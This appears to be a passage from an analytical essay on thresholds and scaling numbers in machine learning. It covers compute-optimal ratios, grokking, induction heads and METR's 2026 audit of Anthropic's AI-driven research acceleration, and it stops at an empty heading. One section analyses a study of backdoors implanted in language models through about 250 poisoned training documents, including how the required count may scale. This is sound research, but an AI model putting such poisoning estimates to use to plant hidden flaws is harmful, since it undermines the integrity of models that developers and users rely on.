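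L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the same as Chinchilla's when k = 1. On two sets of training runs, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula usually predicted larger runs better.

On the first set, a public collection of 404 runs called Farseer, the best ratio fell by about 28% with each tenfold increase in compute. This estimate came from the slopes of the loss surface and didn't rely on either formula. On the second set, which the team trained itself, the fitted exponents imply a rise of about 18%. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) also found a falling ratio for models trained on chemical structures, at compute budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations.

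These differences grow with extrapolation. At ten times the compute of the Farseer runs, the two formulas' recommended ratios differ by a factor of about ten. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that a single formula can be almost as ambiguous. They looked for other constants that fitted four published datasets at least as well as the standard procedure's answer, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit.

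Some studies can't test the ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examined 24 published designs and found some that trained every model at 100 tokens per parameter. In these designs, model size and data grow in proportion, so their effects can't be separated.

### Tokens and parameters as units

If 20 were a property of language or of neural networks, changing the tokenizer shouldn't affect it. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested this with about 1,300 models whose tokens ranged from 1 to 12 bytes of text on average. (A byte is one letter in plain English.) The best ratio of bytes to parameters stayed near 60 for English, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters had to change:

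| Way of splitting the text | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter, at 60 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| Llama 3's tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, which allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 10 |

Bytes are a better unit than tokens here, but they are still partly arbitrary. The best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French and 96 for Russian, whose letters take two bytes each. When the researchers doubled the length of English text by padding it with meaningless bytes, the best ratio rose from 62 to 91.

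Parameters are not a natural unit either. In nanochat, about 55% of the parameters are in lookup tables that add almost no computation. Excluding them would multiply any ratio of tokens to parameters by 2.2.

### What theory says about the ratio

In Chinchilla's formula, the best ratio is constant if α and β are equal. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both should be 1/3 for current language models, because of general features of how these models learn and represent information. If c_N and c_D are the constants that multiply the two terms, the best ratio is

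D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

This would explain why the ratio is constant, but not what its value is. Liu and Gore expect the two constants to depend on the data and the architecture, and the cube magnifies any change. If a new dataset lowers c_D by 21%, the best ratio halves. Their theory is a hypothesis, and the Farseer trend counts against it. But it fits most of the other studies, where the ratio is roughly constant within a setting and differs between settings.

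### How little a round number proves

The number 20 is memorable because it is round, but that is not evidence that it is special. A number is round here if it has a single digit followed or preceded only by zeros, such as 0.3, 20 or 700. If constants are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 84% of them lie within a factor of 1.2 of a round number, so a ratio known to within about 20% will usually be consistent with one. Such a match has 0.7 correct digits on Good's scale, and subtracting 0.95 for the choice among nine leading digits gives a negative score.

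Impressive formulas are just as easy to find. For example, e³ is 20.1, 2π² is 19.7 and 6π is 18.8, and the data can't distinguish between them. Researchers would need several more digits to test such a formula fairly, and the shallow minimum makes these very hard to get.

### Bits stored per parameter

Two other well-known numbers seem to contradict each other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

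Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. It took about 48 bits to specify a person's details, such as their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters can hold these details for roughly 400,000 people. Capacity per parameter was similar across a wide range of model sizes and shapes, provided each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to about 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was unrelated junk, the amount stored after 100 appearances could fall by a factor of 20.

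Morris and colleagues trained models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. They increased the number of sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising, then divided this total by the number of parameters. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the result only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

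The first experiment measures how many facts a model can recall from ordinary sentences after a certain amount of training, and the second measures the maximum amount of random data it can store. There is no reason for the two numbers to agree, and averaging them would be meaningless. Each is fairly stable within its own experiment, but nobody has derived either from theory. Using them for a commercial model would require knowing how often each fact appeared in its training text.

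### The 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents in the training data it takes to give a model a hidden flaw. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also varied the amount of data for the two smallest sizes. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents but was unreliable with 100. They concluded that the number required is nearly constant.

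The experiment rules out the idea that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, since the largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. It is much weaker evidence for an exact constant, because the researchers tested only three counts: 100, 250 and 500. The true requirement could have been just over 100 for the smallest model and just under 250 for the largest. If it grows as a power of model size, the exponent could be as high as

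ln(250/100)/ln(13/0.6) ≈ 0.30

At that rate, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would need about four times as many documents. The number needed could also fall as models grow. Each setting had three seeds, and three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. So 250 is one of the values the researchers chose to test, not an estimate of a critical number.

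### A mixing ratio that moves with model size

Developers often mix a small amount of specialised text into a much larger amount of web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies as the specialised text. A model memorised almost none of the biographies when their share of the mix was below a critical value, even after long training, but the number memorised rose quickly once the share passed that value. They found a similar jump when they held the share fixed and increased model size.

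Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls as A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity. An extra unit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1). Using that unit for a biography lowers the loss in proportion to how often the biography appears, so memorising the biography is worthwhile only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to M^−(α+1). With α = 0.35, increasing capacity tenfold lowers the threshold by a factor of about 22.

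The critical ratio is therefore not universal, but it changes according to a rule that is more useful than a constant would be. The rule also explains why the jump is sharp, since all the biographies appear equally often and so become worth memorising at the same point. Facts in ordinary text vary widely in frequency, so the average over many of them could rise smoothly.

### The golden ratio in synthetic data

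Models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to get worse, and mixing in fresh real data can prevent this. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He et al., 2025) proves that when each round uses equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618.

A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose each round estimates an average from a new batch of real data, with weight w, and an equally large batch generated from the previous estimate, with weight 1 − w. Let s be the variance due to sampling one batch, and V the variance of the estimate after many rounds. The synthetic batch has its own sampling error as well as the error of the previous estimate, so

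V = w²s + (1 − w)²(s + V)

Solving for V gives

V = s × (w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²)

This is smallest when w² + w − 1 = 0, which has the positive solution w ≈ 0.618. The golden ratio appears only because it solves one of the simplest quadratic equations.

The best weight here can be calculated to any precision, but only under the stated assumptions. In the same example, it falls to 0.5 if each round has twice as much synthetic data as real, and rises to 0.73 if each round has half as much. The variance also changes little near its minimum, so with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, a weight of 0.5 makes it only 8% larger.

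The result extends beyond simple averages. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) proved that 0.618 is also best for a type of regression that passes exactly through every data point, whatever the correlations between the input variables. Nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for training large language models, so 0.618 is only a reasonable first guess there.

### Sorting the claims

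Several of these results contain two claims, one about a pattern and one about a number, and the evidence for the pattern is usually better.

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Derived | A weight of 0.618 for real data, with equal batches and the other assumptions of the proofs |
| Empirically stable within the tested range | Parameters and tokens growing in roughly equal proportion, in most studies of web text; about 3.6 bits per parameter for random data; a number of poisoned documents that grows far more slowly than the training data |
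| Setting-dependent | 20 tokens per parameter; about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter; the critical share of specialised text |
| Unsupported | 20 as a universal constant; 250 as an exact critical count; a single storage capacity that covers both facts and random data |

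## Looking for a mechanism that predicts the threshold

The checks so far can show that a curve jumps or bends, but predicting where the next family of models will do the same requires knowing the cause. Researchers often borrow an explanation from physics and call a sudden change in a model a phase transition, like the freezing of water. The term has a strict meaning, so the comparison can be tested, and several groups did so on neural networks in 2026.

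### Phase transitions and smooth crossovers

A phase transition involves a control parameter, such as temperature, and an order parameter, a measured quantity such as a magnet's magnetisation that changes when the control parameter passes a critical value. The change is slightly rounded in any finite sample, so one steep curve is weak evidence of a transition. Physicists therefore compare samples of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. In a true transition, the change keeps narrowing as the sample grows, whereas in a smooth crossover it stops narrowing. The curves for all sizes in a true transition also coincide after a suitable rescaling.

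Suppose an order parameter rises from 0 to 1 around a critical value of 0.4, and the width of the transition is the distance over which the parameter rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Size of system | Width, true transition | Width, smooth crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 1,600 | 0.055 | 0.16 |
| 6,400 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

In the true transition, quadrupling the size halves the width, so multiplying the distance from 0.4 by √size should make the curves coincide. This rescaled distance is 1.0 for size 100 at 0.5, size 400 at 0.45 and size 1,600 at 0.425. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the order parameter is 0.88 at all three points. No such rescaling works for the crossover, but because it also narrows at first, a researcher with only the two smallest sizes could easily mistake it for a transition.

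Ordinary scaling curves don't suit this test, because model size is already the control parameter and can't also serve as the system size. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that changing a network's width or depth changes what kind of model it is. They enlarged the task instead, and they used grokking, which researchers had already studied closely.

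### Grokking

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the possible divisions with a modulus of 97. It got nearly all its training questions right within 1,000 steps, but did little better than guessing on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get those right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking. The climb looks steep when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, but it took up about nine-tenths of the run.

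The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when 25% to 30% of the answers were available for training, each one-point drop in that percentage raised the median time to success by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113. The trained model places each number on several circles and adds by rotating around them. Each circle has its own frequency, which is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to 113, and the model relied on five frequencies. Removing any of the five from the model's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the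 loss by 70%.

This gave them two measures to apply to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only those five are missing.

| Epochs (passes through the data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | still high | starts to fall | rises |
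| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the model built its method without any visible effect on the test loss. The loss then dropped suddenly when weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters at every step, removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies.

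Weight decay may not be essential, though. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without it or some other form of regularisation, but their runs lasted only 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example of grokking. So the explanation may describe a common, faster route to grokking rather than the only one.

The explanation also could not be used to predict when the change would happen, because both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished model uses. Nanda and colleagues state that they have no general way to make this prediction.

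### Finite-size tests of grokking

Bi and colleagues used the modulus as the size of the system, since a larger modulus means a larger task for the same model. Their control parameter was the share of all possible sums used for training. For the order parameter, they compared the variance of the model's internal activity along its five leading directions with the variance along the rest. They trained 6,500 models on addition, with 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, ten training shares and 50 seeds for each combination. Another 3,300 runs covered the region near the threshold, with moduli up to 397.

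The change became narrower as the modulus grew. The curves of a statistic describing the spread across seeds crossed at nearly the same training share for every modulus, about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in the second. The variation between seeds also peaked near the threshold. This peak keeps growing with size in a true transition but levels off in a crossover. A power law fitted the peaks better than a levelling-off curve, by 11.4 AIC points in the first set and 16.8 in the second.

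That is better evidence than a steep curve, but it has gaps:

- The levelling-off curve was A(1 − e^(−bp)), where p is the modulus, and this can never rise faster than in proportion to p. If the true peaks rose faster than that over the tested range, the power law would win even if they levelled off later.
- The largest modulus was only 7.5 times the smallest. On this range, Bi and colleagues found that rescaling the curves to make them coincide was unreliable.
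- The pattern weakened when they compared the ten leading directions with the rest instead of five.
- They couldn't tell whether the order parameter itself jumps or only changes very steeply.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the missing rescaling, but along a different axis, training time. In 350 runs with different moduli, curves of test accuracy against training time fell close to a common curve after time was multiplied by p^(1/ν), where p is the modulus and ν = 1.444 comes from the paper's theory. The best-fitting values of ν were 1.50 for average accuracy and 1.39 for the time taken to reach the halfway point. This agreement is less precise than it looks, because all three values predict nearly the same narrowing when the modulus doubles: a factor of 1.62 for the theoretical value, and 1.59 and 1.65 for the fitted ones.

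Other groups designed their studies differently. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) compares eight network sizes and tracks a measure of how updates spread through the network. This measure changes continuously during training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares three model sizes at three levels of weight decay, with ten seeds each, and describes this as too little for a rescaling test. None of these studies replicates another, since each varies something different. Together they make it plausible that networks far smaller than any commercial language model undergo a transition in modular arithmetic.

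### Induction heads

A better link to language models comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads form in a short window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The gap by which loss at the 500th token was lower than at the 50th grew from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss used throughout) to about 0.4. The loss curve also had a visible bump during this window.

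Individual predictions changed as expected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the window, a model was worse at predicting that first "Potter" because it predicted another "Dursley".

One-layer models never went through the change. An induction head has to match the current token against the token before each candidate, and in a standard transformer this takes two layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token and its predecessor, which makes one layer enough. If induction heads cause the improvement, this alteration should make one-layer models improve too and might make deeper models improve earlier, and it did both.

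*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why altering the architecture gives stronger evidence than removing the heads from a finished model. Removal shows that the ability depends on the heads at that point in training, but only the altered architecture tests whether their formation produced the ability.

The case is weaker for large models because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 saved copies of each and did not remove heads from the full-scale ones. They also note that something else, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

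The window isn't universal either. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that, in models with about a billion parameters, induction heads were fully formed after 20 to 23 billion tokens of DCLM, a web dataset, but after about 6 billion tokens of the Pile, another dataset. A second change, in which heads learn to place unused attention on the first token, reached its halfway point at 264 billion tokens in one DCLM model and 419 billion in the other. It was sharp in only one of the combinations of data and architecture, and gradual in the rest.

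| Change | Axis along which it is sharp | Role of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking in the 2022 and 2023 studies | Training time | Recurs in several small architectures |
| Grokking in the first finite-size test | Share of possible sums used for training | Held fixed |
| Formation of induction heads | Training time | None found, beyond the need for two layers |
| Parking attention on the first token | Training time, in some models only | About a billion parameters throughout |

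None of these jumps occurs as model size increases, the usual axis in claims about emergent abilities, but a jump during training can look like one that does. Suppose a developer trains every model in a family on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters stops at 2 billion tokens, before the window found in 2022, while one with 300 million continues to 6 billion and passes through it. A plot of the finished models would show a threshold between 100 million and 300 million parameters, which would disappear if the developer trained the smaller model for longer.

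### The small-transformer study of November 2025

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also concerns training time. The study trained one model of 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, with five seeds, and sampled text from it over 600 epochs. A word counted as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then fell.

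The study's main measure is the variance of word counts divided by their mean, calculated in windows of 21 words. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the usual null model for independent random events. For correct words, the ratio began near 1 and later fell well below it, and for incorrect words it did the reverse. The study interprets this as a shift from random to orderly use of words.

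A simpler null model produces the same swap. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then follows a binomial distribution, whose variance divided by its mean is 1 − q. The same ratio for incorrect words is q. If q rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, with no transition and no new order in the text. The two ratios aren't separate evidence, because the correct and incorrect words in each window always add up to 21. The study's other statistical probe, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, has the same problem.

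Counting whole words also has the same problem as exact match, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The study takes the temporary surge of incorrect words as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two states. But a model that starts writing longer strings has many more ways to be wrong, since there are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 possible three-letter strings.

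These objections don't explain why several curves have a cusp in the same 20 epochs. Something may well have changed quickly there, and a single lucky run is unlikely to be the cause because the study used five seeds. But it used only one model size and one dataset, so it can't show whether the change narrows with size, and it lists finite-size scaling as future work. It also didn't test whether altering a supposed cause moved the cusp.

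### Forecasts from smaller models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a way to forecast a breakpoint using only models that still perform at chance. Finetuning, in this case extra training on the task itself, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more finetuning data moves the breakpoint further. The method runs in four steps:

1. Save copies of a model at many points during pretraining.
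2. Finetune each copy on several different amounts of task data, and test it.
3. Fit the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise as k(log D)^a + C, where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, a and C are constants.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the breakpoint without finetuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true breakpoint. They then left out the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the forecast worked with models trained using 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

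These leads are much shorter than the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but that forecast concerned an ability the smaller models already had. The researchers also knew the true breakpoints and compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks, so the errors are probably smaller than they would be on a new task.

The method made one forecast for models that didn't yet exist, on a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. It put the breakpoint about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which corresponds to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this without a larger model trained on the same data. The conversion also suggests that a tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a 4.6-fold increase in size, 0.1 nats corresponds to about a 2.8-fold increase.

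Finetuning predicts the breakpoint but doesn't explain it. The researchers don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability the model already had.

A newer result comes closer to a law for one mechanism. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

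N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each update, this gives about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, but mostly on runs used to fit the exponents. Six of the combinations gave similar results with two more seeds. A harder test would be to predict the starting point for new combinations of batch and context size before training those models.

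Aoyama and colleagues also identified a condition for induction heads to form at all. They generated artificial text and varied how often a token recurred within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it. According to their fitted boundary, if recurring tokens filled 10% of positions, the same token had to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If they filled only 1%, it had to follow about 89% of the time. The threshold is therefore a curve, so quoting a single critical amount of repetition would be misleading.

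### Changing the cause

Anyone can invent a mechanism after seeing where a threshold fell, much as Eddington added one to his predicted value of 136 for the inverse fine-structure constant after measurements came out near 137. The best protection is an intervention, in which researchers calculate how far changing the supposed cause should move the threshold, then change it and measure how far the threshold moves.

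Many interventions test only the direction of an effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only at intermediate sizes, so a network that starts with large weights can memorise its data long before it generalises. Using this idea, they produced grokking in tasks with images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held parts of a network's internal activity fixed throughout training, which let them identify three smaller circuits that interact to form induction heads and affect when the heads appear.

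*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) also tested the amount. In its task, a model receives T vectors, each made of d random numbers, and has to apply an unknown rule to one of them. At first the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of it and the model learns the rule slowly. Attending to the relevant vector helps little until the model has learned some of the rule. Learning the rule and learning where to attend then speed each other up, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

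They calculated from the equations for this process that the length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d/B, where B now means the number of times the relevant vector appears. The table shows the effect of quadrupling each quantity, according to both this formula and the curves they fitted to their experiments.

| Fourfold increase in | Predicted plateau | Simplified model | Standard two-layer transformer |
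|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence length, T | 4 times as long | 3.9 times as long | 3.0 times as long |
| Numbers per vector, d | 2 times as long | 2.0 times as long | 6.0 times as long |
| Appearances of the relevant vector, B | 4 times shorter | 3.9 times shorter | 3.0 times shorter |

The theory's predictions hold in the simplified model it describes. In the transformer, every change is in the predicted direction but not of the predicted size, and the effect of d is three times as large as predicted. Zucchet and colleagues traced the differences to the training algorithm, the architecture and details of the task. The mechanism may still be right for transformers, but its formula can't yet predict when one will learn the task.

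A good intervention also includes changes that should not move the threshold. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many stretches of real text contained repeated word pairs. This made the induction heads stronger or weaker but did not significantly change when they began to form, which supports their view that batch size and context size determine when the heads start forming, while repetition affects how strongly they then develop.

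The effect of context size is still in dispute. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts delayed learning in a recall task that an induction head can solve. In the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, quadrupling the context length made induction heads start to form earlier by a factor of 2.4 when measured in updates, but later by a factor of 1.7 when measured in tokens. They suggest that a longer context speeds learning by supplying more text per update and more repetition, but slows it by making the relevant token harder to find. This explanation fits both studies, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, lengthening the context while keeping the text per update and the amount of repetition fixed should make induction heads form later.

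## Auditing the accelerations reported in 2026

In November 2026, METR published two claims of a kink in AI progress, one in an index of benchmark scores and the other in a loss curve. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On 24 November it reported that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

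### Anthropic's capability index

AECI is Anthropic's version of ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic joins its results to Epoch AI's public data, but few scores link the two collections, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with its ECI. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a kinked line with its breakpoint at a chosen earlier model, then divides the slope after that point by the slope before it.

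METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and analysed benchmark scores that included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Analysis | Growth in AECI since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
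| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

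The assumption matters because nobody can observe directly how much harder one task is than another. If the index places the hardest tasks further apart, it also places the newest models further apart. In METR's main analysis the later slope is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must be about 15. With the earlier slope held at 15, the same test results would give a later slope of 16.5 points a year at a ratio of 1.1 and about 44 at a ratio of 2.9.

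All of these ratios are above 1, and Anthropic's models also improve faster in late 2025 on ordinary ECI. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore fairly strong, although the two indices share some data.

Including every developer lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa also mentions a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025, which would flatten the earlier trend line and inflate the ratio.

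The comparison period could account for some of the 1.4 ratio. Epoch AI's rates are 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. At those rates, a developer that switched to reasoning models in September 2024 would have averaged 11.5 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025. If it then continued at 14, its ratio would be 1.2 even with no acceleration after October 2025.

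### The Mythos jump

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, people asked whether it was a one-off jump or a sign of faster progress. Mythos is a larger model family than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight models on its frontier up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the error bars.

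*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in ECI from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into METR's time horizon. The conversion gives 2.86 doublings in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. Few of METR's tasks take close to 87 hours, so that figure is an extrapolation, and an error in the conversion would affect it exponentially.

Opus 4.7 was evidence for a jump, because if something had sped up all of Anthropic's research, the next Opus model should have benefited too. But Opus 4.7 may have been too far along in training to benefit from what Anthropic learned from Mythos, or from using Mythos as a research assistant.

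A one-time jump in scores can also look like a change in slope. Suppose the true slope stays at 15 points a year, and one model raises the level by 5.8 points five months after the breakpoint. A kinked line fitted to evenly spaced models over the first year would climb about 23 points a year after the breakpoint, or about 1.5 times the true slope. With a second year of data, that ratio would drop to about 1.2.

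Mythos alone could therefore explain a good part of METR's 1.9, but not all of it, because the unreleased models continue to climb faster than the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, and that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models also raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, whereas a single jump would have lowered it.

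A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, raised that ratio to 1.69. These fits were exploratory, and dprkay notes that the whole pattern could be noise because the error bars are very large.

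The graph has other weaknesses as a sample:

- Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models, in which case they add little independent evidence about the trend. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.
- The slope depends on the model family. Without Mythos, the recent models climb about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them has to bend. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, which would make their current slope temporary.
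- An unreleased model has no release date, so METR needs another one, and Brinsa singles out the day when most Anthropic employees could first use it. At 29 points a year, a two-month gap between that day and a public release is worth almost 5 points. Mixing the two kinds of date could therefore create an error nearly as large as the Mythos jump.

Anthropic has recalculated the ratio as new models came out, and someone had to choose October 2025 as the breakpoint. The 95% interval also doesn't account for either form of searching. METR did publish how much the result varies with its analysis choices, which is the recommended remedy when the data already exist. Without that range, the 1.9 would look much more certain than it is.

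### Why 1.9 can't settle the twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research, and the argument over whether the company has crossed it is about whether AI has doubled the pace of that research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

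The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

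A difference of 1.5% separates 1.97 from 2. The 95% interval for AECI runs from 25% below 2 to 40% above it. A small change in the earlier slope is enough to reverse the verdict: 29 divided by 15 is 1.9, but 29 divided by the 13.6 that Anthropic found in the spring is 2.1. (Anthropic's index may have changed between the two fits, so 2.1 is only an illustration.)

Even a precise AECI ratio wouldn't be enough to check Anthropic's August statement, because the ratio compares progress now with progress before October 2025, while the statement compares research with AI to research without it. To get from one to the other, we need to know how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's subjective guess is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

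Suppose that guess is right. AECI progress is 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without the extra help from AI, progress would have been 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes it 1.9/1.18, or 1.6 times as fast. For AI to double the speed, the AECI ratio would have to be about 2.7, which is still inside the 95% interval. If AI had already made research 10% faster during the earlier period, the factor of 1.6 becomes 1.7.

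These calculations also treat a year's gain in AECI as a year's worth of research. The index covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and progress on open-ended work might have sped up less. METR's overall conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on these tasks at about twice the old rate, and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

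Anthropic employees' own estimates are much higher. Brinsa reports that those who answered informal Slack polls in October put their speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it is compatible with a far smaller effect on the company as a whole. If half of a project's time goes to work that becomes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs, the project finishes 1.85 times as fast.

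When an estimate is this close to the line, it may be sensible for a policy to treat the company as having crossed it. METR comes close to this when it says it is plausible that the early warning threshold has been crossed. That is a judgement about risk, which the AECI slope can inform but not determine.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

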